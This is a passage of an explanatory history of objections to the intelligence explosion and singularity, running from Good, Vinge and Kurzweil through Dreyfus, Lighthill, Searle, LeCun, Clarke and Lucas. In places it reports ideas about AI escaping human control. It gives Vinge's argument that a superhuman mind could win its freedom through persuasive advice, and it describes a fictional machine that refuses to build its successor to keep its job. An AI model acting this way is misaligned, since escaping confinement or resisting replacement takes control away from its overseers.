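# Objections to the intelligence explosion and the singularity, 1965 to 2026

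## What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave the standard argument for it in the 1960s. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every kind of mental work would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would soon be far more intelligent than people. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the process in which an AI designs a better AI, which then does the same. They call an intellect far above the best human minds a superintelligence.

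The technological singularity, a looser idea than the intelligence explosion, is a point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Writers differ on which of the two they mean. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the term in 1983 and again in 1993. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much wider public in 2005 and predicted the year it would happen.

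Critics of the intelligence explosion and the singularity either deny that a machine can match a person at all, or accept that it can but deny that runaway growth follows. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did not all predict the same thing, so a reader needs to know what each of them wrote to tell which claim an objection addresses.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of machines that build better machines is older than computers. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to Samuel Butler, who wrote in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. They also describe a 1932 story by John W. Campbell in which machines design a super-intelligent machine to fight off an alien invasion, and that machine starts further rounds of still better ones. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would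 soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this remark among the forerunners of Good's argument.

Good (1959) gave his first version of the argument in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. He expected people to hand over every problem of science and technology to the machines, followed by either a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

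The version that everyone quotes is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long article in the yearbook *Advances in Computers*. It grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of it concerns memory, meaning and the wiring of the brain. The argument for an explosion takes up one paragraph near the start, and it runs in four steps:

1. Definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
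2. Premise: designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. Inference: an ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Conclusion: there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and the machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step relies on the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If people can build the first one, a far better designer should be able to build something better still. The fourth step also requires the improvements to continue and to come quickly. Good used the word "unquestionably" for this step, but his paragraph gives no growth rate, number of generations or estimate of the time between them. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premises.

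Good's definition describes a machine already far beyond the cleverest person, so his argument also has to explain how machines get there from ordinary human ability. He addressed this gap in answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody had any reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could, for double the cost, build an ultraintelligent one. On this view, human-level intelligence is a stage only a short way from ultraintelligence.

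Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was much of an obstacle, because such a machine could instead improve itself, bit by bit and "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. His explosion could therefore happen through a line of successors or through a single machine that keeps improving itself.

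Good then wrote the article's best-known sentence, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say how to make it docile. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. Yet he opened the article by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote the famous paragraph almost always leave this opening out.

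Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He expected such a machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He guessed that the first one would be a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel. It would be fluent in ordinary language and would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He would not guess at the design of later machines, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all. He said his conclusions were primarily his own opinions, as they had to be in a paper on this subject at that time.

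### Vinge's wall across the future

The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann, whereas Good wrote of an "explosion". In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's recollection is the only surviving record of the conversation, and it contains nothing about machines that outthink people.

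Vinge combined the two ideas. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as hard to see through as the centre of a black hole. He made the full case ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted both Ulam and Good but departed from each. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches. He thought Good had seen the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described, he argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

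Vinge's singularity does not depend on artificial intelligence alone. He listed four routes:

- engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity;
- the link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biologists improve the human intellect itself.

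He suspected that the routes through people were much easier than pure AI, because in people nature has already solved the hardest problems.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He thought that writing the software would take many false starts, so machines would probably become self-aware only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

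Vinge argued that progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A being that ran such simulations faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years might happen within the next century, and Vinge considered the possibility that the decisive change would take a month or two, or a day or two.

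Vinge's most distinctive claim is that prediction fails at the singularity, which he called "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science-fiction writers had met this problem first, because they tried to write specific stories about what technology would do, and more and more of them felt an opaque wall across the future. To explain why, he distinguished two sorts of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind that runs very fast, and one can at least imagine it. A strongly superhuman mind is different in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of doggy living, in a dog's mind run at enormous speed, would add up to one human insight. Most speculation concerned weakly superhuman minds, but he believed the world after the singularity would be one of strongly superhuman minds.

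Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman mind confined. If it thought a million times faster than its captors, it would have years of its own time to find helpful-sounding advice that would set it free. He also doubted that governments could stop the research by banning it, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military edge, so a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. But he claimed only that the singularity will happen if it can. He allowed that it might be impossible, either because machines cannot think, as some philosophers argue, or because single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. In the second case, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. The sign that the singularity was impossible would be hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not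 automate the growing complexity of design. The world would then enter a golden age, but progress would end.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil made forecasts by extrapolating past trends, whereas Vinge thought the future beyond the singularity was largely unpredictable. Kurzweil published his forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and restated them in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He based them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next one.

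Kurzweil's main evidence is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. He charts it from 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward represent equal multiplications, and the points fall roughly along a straight line. He estimates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the sequel as it did in 2005, which is thirteen or fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. He treats Moore's law, the observation that chip makers keep fitting more transistors on a chip, as one part of a longer trend that goes back to the electromechanical calculators of the 1880s. Any single technology levels off. When vacuum tubes could shrink no further, engineers turned to transistors, and he expects another technology to take over when transistors reach their limits.

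The first of Kurzweil's two dates is 2029. He has said since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that human judges will be unable to tell it from a person in a conversation by text. He treats this as the arrival of human-level AI, though he thinks a machine able to pass would already be far better than the best people in most fields. It would have to hide this to pass, because solving any mathematical problem instantly, for example, would reveal that it was a machine.

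Kurzweil's second date is 2045, the year of his singularity, which, unlike Good's and Vinge's, is a change in people themselves. He expects that in the 2030s self-improving AI and very small-scale engineering will let people connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied their intelligence millions of times over. The AI becomes an extension of its users rather than a rival. He also writes that people's survival is in question if they fail to manage the dangers.

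Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics as a metaphor, and he denies that the rate of change will become infinite. The metaphor refers to our inability to comprehend such a large shift with our present minds. He expects people to cope with the shift because their minds will improve quickly enough as it happens.

### Three kinds of growth

Much of the later argument depends on which of three shapes a growth curve has, but people often use "exponential" loosely to mean anything fast.

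In exponential growth, a quantity gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. Its rate of growth is proportional to its present size x, which is written dx/dt = kx, where k is a constant. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, then 2.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years. The formula reaches infinity at year 20, a point mathematicians call a singularity. No physical quantity can follow the formula all the way there, so growth must depart from it before then.

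Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling K. Its equation is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), where the term in brackets shrinks towards zero as x approaches K.

In the table each quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
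| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20.0 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16.0 | no value | 7.4 |
| 80 | 256.0 | no value | 9.9 |

The exponential and logistic curves stay close for twenty years, so someone with only the first ten years of slightly noisy data could not tell which curve the quantity was following.

Good did not specify a growth curve. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he described new generations of minds arriving on ever shorter time scales, which is closer to hyperbolic growth, at least if each generation improves on the last by the same factor. Under Kurzweil's law, growth is exponential, though in 2005 he thought the real pace was somewhat faster because success attracts money, which speeds up the work.

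### Six claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that the different meanings of "singularity" contradict one another. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but Good's view implies that those trends would turn sharply upward at that point, and Vinge's implies that nobody can extend them beyond it.

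It is therefore safer to consider the claims in the forecasts separately. A person can accept that machines will reach human level and reject everything after it. Someone else can believe in a very fast explosion but think any predicted date for it is worthless, or expect machines to improve themselves slowly and steadily for centuries. The first kind of critic disputes the first row below, while the second kind disputes only one or more of the others.

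| Claim | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines reach human level | Yes, and for perhaps double the cost they go far past it | Yes, if machine minds are possible; networks, brain–computer links or biology may produce superhuman minds first | Yes, when a machine passes the Turing test |
| They then improve themselves | Yes, by designing successors or by adding equipment to themselves | Yes, superhuman minds create still more intelligent ones | Yes, in the 2030s, while people merge with them |
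| Improvement accelerates | Yes, in an "explosion", with no rate given | Yes, each step takes less time than the last | Yes, exponentially, and never to infinity |
| It goes very far | Machines leave human intelligence far behind | A change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth | Human minds grow millions of times more powerful |
| It happens by a date | An ultraintelligent machine more probable than not before the twentieth century ends | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity around 2045 |
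| Its results cannot be foreseen | Society changes in an "unimaginable way" | Yes, and this is what makes it a singularity | Only in part: present minds cannot comprehend it, but enhanced minds will adapt |

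## Early doubts that machines could match human intelligence, 1965 to 1980

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every person at designing machines. In the fifteen years after he published it, the best-known critics of AI argued that nobody could build such a machine, or at least not with the computers and methods of the time. Some, like the philosopher J. R. Lucas, reasoned from Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof, but most pointed to what programs were failing to do. If these critics were right, the explosion could not begin, but they gave no reason to think that it would stop once it had begun.

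Critics of Good's inference itself are hard to find in this period. A reader of *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's timeline of ideas about dangerous AI up to 1993, complained that he had left out the many clever people who doubted the intelligence explosion. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised it before 1993, the reader named no one from before that year and replied that people seldom argue against an idea until others have made it popular. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is at least a partial exception. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he asked whether AI programs would ever become "superintelligent", and answered that he did not know and was not sure the concept made sense. He did not develop this passing doubt into a case against Good.

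### Dreyfus and four human abilities

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the most influential early attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). It grew out of a 1964 talk at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and appeared in the same year as Good's article. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus compared such forecasts with the results and found that in every area work had stalled after a dramatic early success. The chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and a leading researcher in the field now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim".

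Dreyfus thought the stalls all happened because digital computers work on separate, explicit items of information and people often do not. He described four human abilities that he believed no digital computer could have.

Dreyfus called the first "fringe consciousness", and illustrated it with a chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player first notices that his opponent's Rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions in analysing a move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have checked the pieces one by one. He must have been dimly aware of the whole board, Dreyfus argued, in the way that people hear a clock ticking but notice it only when it stops. To the possible reply that the player searches unconsciously, Dreyfus asked why he would then switch to slow,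 conscious search just when he spots the Rook.

People can also tell the essential from the accidental. One program by Newell, Shaw and Simon planned its solutions to logic problems by first solving a simplified version. To make the simplified version, they sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus pointed out that they did this sorting themselves, before the program ran, and that it was the step that took insight. A second program could perhaps do the sorting, but it would also need a way to tell what mattered, and so would any program that supplied one.

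Dreyfus illustrated tolerance of ambiguity with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who had lost faith in it. A boy finds the toy box he was looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, because the number of facts a translator might need is infinite. Dreyfus added that people clear up ambiguity only as far as they have to. "Stand near me" can mean pressed close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when one scientist says it to another at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He thought a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word first, which would be circular because each word's meaning depends on the others.

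The fourth ability, "perspicuous grouping", combines the other three. A person can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by thinking of a typical Cézanne. Cézannes may have no single feature in common, so no list of features will identify them all.

On this basis Dreyfus expected programs to succeed at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as logic or tic-tac-toe, to manage chess only to a small extent, and to fail at everyday language. He limited the claim to digital computers. He accepted that the brain is a physical device that a digital computer could simulate in principle, but argued that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. He thought serious progress would need a different sort of computer.

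He also rejected the assumption that intelligence is a continuum along which machines were steadily advancing. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress towards the moon. If he was right, improving programs did not bring researchers closer to building Good's machine.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, answered Hubert Dreyfus in a long and bad-tempered draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert accused Dreyfus of getting most of his facts wrong and of repeatedly committing two fallacies.

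Papert called one of Dreyfus's arguments the "superhuman human" fallacy. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses could never consider everything that might matter, such as whether the jockey had just quarrelled with the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any person will also sometimes do worse than another intelligent person, so Dreyfus was faulting the machine for lacking an ability that no human has.

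The "unthinkable" fallacy is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of it. Papert's example was the conclusion that no procedure could handle words whose meanings depend on each other. By the same reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because x depends on y and y depends on x, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1. Programmers regularly write definitions that refer to themselves, and these work if the programmer is careful.

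Papert's best point was that Dreyfus ignored scale. Dreyfus had written that in checkers one can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. With only five choices at each move, that comes to about 95 trillion sequences, and a computer that examined a million a second would need three years to choose a single move. Papert wrote that Dreyfus knew of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if the programs of the 1960s had failed, Dreyfus should have asked whether a computer a thousand or a million times larger would fail as well.

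Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He protested, fairly, that he was describing the state of programs in 1965 and not making a prediction. But he had also suggested in the same paper that programs were probably near the limit of what they could do, which is harder to excuse.

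Papert showed that Dreyfus had not proved his case, but not that a computer could do the things in dispute. He admitted that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem and that he could not yet point to a machine that recognised family resemblances.

### Lighthill's other explosion

The complaint of stagnation soon reached the field's funders. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and consulted about fifty people, including I. J. Good. The council published his survey, with replies from specialists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

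Lighthill approved of advanced automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He saw much less reason to pay for the work in between, which he called "building robots", by which he meant machines that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. He argued that one general cause of the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a chess position has 30 legal moves, Papert's rough figure, then looking two moves ahead means considering 900 sequences, six moves means 729 million, and ten means about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead. A method that does well on a small problem can therefore be useless on a realistic one of the same kind.

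The same arithmetic could count against Good's inference if each machine faced a much larger search for its successor than the last one did. But Lighthill was advising on research grants, and he used it to criticize the programs of his day. His survey badly damaged AI's standing in British universities and with their main funder for almost a decade.

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They usually used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it, such as a rule for deciding which moves to ignore. McCarthy conceded that some researchers had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics, and that the field had so far been "only moderately successful". Lighthill was disappointed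 that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur, though eight years earlier Dreyfus had found none that could play even amateur chess. McCarthy had a £250 bet on stronger play by 1978, but he lost the bet to David Levy, a Scottish chess master, who beat the best program that year.

### The ignorance explosion

Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, worried instead about human limits. In "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974), he argued that scientific knowledge keeps growing while the amount one person can absorb does not, so people understand a smaller and smaller share of the society they live in.

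Lukasiewicz linked this problem to Good's ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he repeated Good's ideas that human survival may depend on building such a machine early, or that the machine may take over and make people redundant. He added that a "merely intelligent man" could hardly hope to predict what it would do, though the temptation to speculate "seems irresistible".

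That is close to the argument Vinge made in full nineteen years later. Lukasiewicz doubted the forecasts, but he did not deny that the machine could exist or that it would build better ones. His doubt is a real difficulty for anyone who describes life after a singularity in detail, as Kurzweil does.

### What computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, also worried that people were coming to depend on systems that nobody understood. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it, she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought programs like it could one day treat patients.

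These reactions shocked Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued on moral grounds that computers should not act as judges or therapists, however well they might perform. Unlike Dreyfus, he saw no way to set an upper limit on the intelligence that computers might in principle reach. But he thought this intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because a computer does not live a human life. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point, because a judge's decisions require compassion and wisdom as well as knowledge.

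Weizenbaum's objection counts against Good's expectation that people will hand over every problem to the machines, if that expectation is read as advice. It doesn't count against the prediction that an explosion will happen. If the objection is read as a forecast that people will refuse to use the machines, Vinge's argument about bans counts against it, because those who refuse may lose out to those who don't. Weizenbaum could accept that and still hold that refusing is right.

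### Searle's room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, even if the computer behaves exactly like a person. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The rules tell him which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what this man does.

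Many critics replied that the man, the rulebook and the paper together form a system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that even if the man memorised the rules and left the room, he would not understand a word of Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

The intelligence explosion does not depend on whether Searle's room understands Chinese. Searle assumes from the start that its replies are as good as a native speaker's. If the slips ask for computer designs instead, and the rules are equally good, the room will produce excellent designs, which is all Good's argument requires. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the point with chess programs, which need no consciousness to pursue a goal very effectively. They adopt a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so they judge a machine's intelligence by its results.

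Consciousness matters a great deal to whether the outcome would be desirable. Good wrote in 1970 that if conscious people died out and the machines that replaced them could not be conscious, only a "zombie world" would remain, with no one to take an interest in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, which he thought better than many human societies of the past. Consciousness matters more to Kurzweil's position, because he expects people to move much of their thinking into computers. If Searle is right, that part of their thinking would involve no understanding.

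### What machines have done since

Dreyfus's examples are specific enough to compare with what machines can now do.

In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat the world chess champion. It used the method Dreyfus had called "counting out", examining around 200 million positions a second with rules that programmers and chess masters had largely written by hand. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, is closer to the chess player Dreyfus described. It learned by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest conventional program of the time while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second. It could do this because a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical connections, directed it towards promising moves without being told which features of a position to look for.

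Language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, now handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a test made of such sentences. In one, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the machine has to say what is too big. By 2019 the best models were answering about 90 per cent correctly, though some items contained accidental clues. Bar-Hillel was right that nobody could write down all the facts a translator needs and have a computer search the list, but the models learned what they needed from examples.

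Image recognition followed the same pattern after 2012. Neural networks can learn to sort paintings by artist from labelled examples, which is roughly how Dreyfus thought people do it.

The ability to tell the essential from the accidental is harder to test. One of the better attempts is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

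All these systems run on digital computers, so the claim Dreyfus made in 1965 was wrong. He was right about the narrower class of programs made of explicit facts and rules, which never came close to people at translation and recognition. The programs that came close learned from examples. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that worked naturally with patterns and "vague similarities". Neural networks nearly fit that description, although they are software on ordinary chips.

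Papert was also partly wrong. He was right that size mattered, and today's networks need computers vastly bigger than any he had. But he mocked the "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from self-organising networks, and theirs was the approach that worked. Good was one of them, and guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a very large neural network. Dreyfus's argument against hand-written rules still holds, but it didn't apply to the machine Good had in mind.

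### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun holds the current version of this doubt. He developed neural networks for reading images in the late 1980s and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, a September 2026 article in the magazine Alliancy. In a 2022 paper, he argued that an intelligent machine needs an internal model of how the world behaves so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He said it should learn this model largely by observation, as infants do. He thinks text contains too little knowledge of how the world behaves.

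The amount of text these models need is the best evidence for him. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A child hears or reads something like 100 million words by the early teens, so the model took in roughly 150,000 times as much. AI agents also still have trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, so it is weak evidence of a limitation.

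The strongest evidence on the other side is the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the games test how well a system learns something new. A model that had only memorised text should do badly at them, but the best score went from almost nothing to more than half within six months. LeCun's supporters can point out that the result depended heavily on the software around the model, and that simple games are far from the physical world. The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that the model has reached general intelligence. It is also somewhat unclear which systems the argument is about. Developers now train these models extensively by trial and error after the text-prediction stage, so LeCun could be right about pure text predictors and wrong about the systems that companies sell.

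LeCun expects machines to reach human level by a route other than language models, so his objection is mainly a problem for people who base early predictions on those models. The limits he sees in language models may not even delay an explosion, because Good's inference uses only one of the abilities in his definition, the design of machines. A language model could be very good at designing machines while lacking much of what a child knows about the physical world.

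## Clarke's forecasts, and Davis and Hersh on mechanised thought

LeCun's objection applies to one kind of program, but several philosophers and mathematicians have argued from mathematics that no computer program could match a person. Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer who created *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick, distrusted such proofs. He collected examples of experts who had declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it, and he expected machines to overtake people.

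### Clarke's date for ultraintelligent machines

Clarke's essay for Playboy, *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), quotes Good and follows him closely. Clarke thought that machines, once intelligent, would rapidly improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction". He expected ultraintelligent machines to follow within a few generations of computers, and thought a generation might by then last only a few months, a figure that Good's famous paragraph didn't give.

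Clarke was concerned about what would happen to people. Good had compared building the machine to playing with fire, which had once "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke answered that people might now be the other animals. Even so, he expected people and machines to live side by side for centuries with little contact. He recommended studying the Amish of Pennsylvania, who live comfortably inside a larger society whose technology they mostly reject.

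Clarke gave a date for the ultra-intelligent machine in a talk at the California Institute of Technology. The talk dates from about 1970, since he mentioned that the communications satellite Early Bird, launched in April 1965, was five years old. He said that two developments would make "any discussion of the future meaningless". These were contact with intelligent aliens, which might happen tomorrow or in a thousand years, and the ultra-intelligent machine, which would "probably" arrive by 2001. He mentioned this only briefly before moving on to whale ranches, the death of cities and a breed of clever chimpanzee that would end the shortage of servants. Vinge later built his idea of the singularity on much the same point about ultra-intelligent machines.

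No such machine arrived by 2001. In the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, long extracts of which Arsov (2025) reprints in *Quotes*, Clarke had already admitted that a computer like HAL, the talking machine in *2001*, had proved "far more difficult" to build than AI enthusiasts had imagined. Clarke (2003), in *Tomorrow's Explorers*, called most computers "high-speed half-wits" but still thought that machines might well turn out to be our successors. He had written in the introduction to *Profiles of the Future* that he cared only about what would happen, not when.

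### Failures of nerve and of imagination

In "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (first published in 1962), Clarke argued that the first tools turned apes into people and so made the apes obsolete, and that thinking machines would make people obsolete in turn. He rejected the idea that no machine can be more intelligent than its designers. Many readers took comfort in that idea, but Clarke thought it should not comfort them even if it were true. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned that a machine might act so fast that people would understand what it was doing only when it was too late to object. Clarke did not fear any of this, because he believed, without offering evidence, that more intelligent beings are more cooperative.

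The book's account of how experts go wrong has lasted better. Clarke called it a failure of nerve when an expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. One example in Arsov's extracts is A. W. Bickerton, a professor who claimed in 1926 to prove that no rocket could reach the moon. He argued that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape from the earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, contains less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not even lift itself. His arithmetic was sound, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape too. It can burn close to the ground and pass its energy to a much smaller load, which is how the Soviet probe Lunik II reached the moon in 1959.

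A failure of imagination is more excusable, because the fact that matters is still undiscovered. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements by the light they give off, proved him wrong within decades. Clarke drew his "First Law" from such cases: when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong.

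Clarke chose cases in which experts had been wrong, so his examples cannot show how often experts are wrong. Physicists have also called perpetual motion impossible, and nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine. Clarke's examples are all about whether something can happen at all. They give no reason to think that a machine, once built, would improve itself quickly, so a critic who doubts only the speed of the intelligence explosion is not repeating Bickerton's mistake.

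Another Clarke, the Australian information-systems specialist Roger Clarke, wrote a two-part article, "Asimov's Laws of Robotics", for the magazine *Computer* in 1993 and 1994. He examined the rules the novelist Isaac Asimov invented to keep fictional robots obedient, and concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot's behaviour. His conclusion counts against Good's hope for a "docile" machine, but it concerns control, not runaway growth.

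### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument against thinking machines has something in common with Bickerton's. The mathematics is correct, and the dispute is over an assumption.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, meaning fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Take any such system, F, that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, which means that it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, used this result in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961) to argue that no machine can equal a human mind:

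1. Suppose that some machine can do all the mathematics a certain person can do. Everything the machine proves follows from a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, and the same holds for any other machine.

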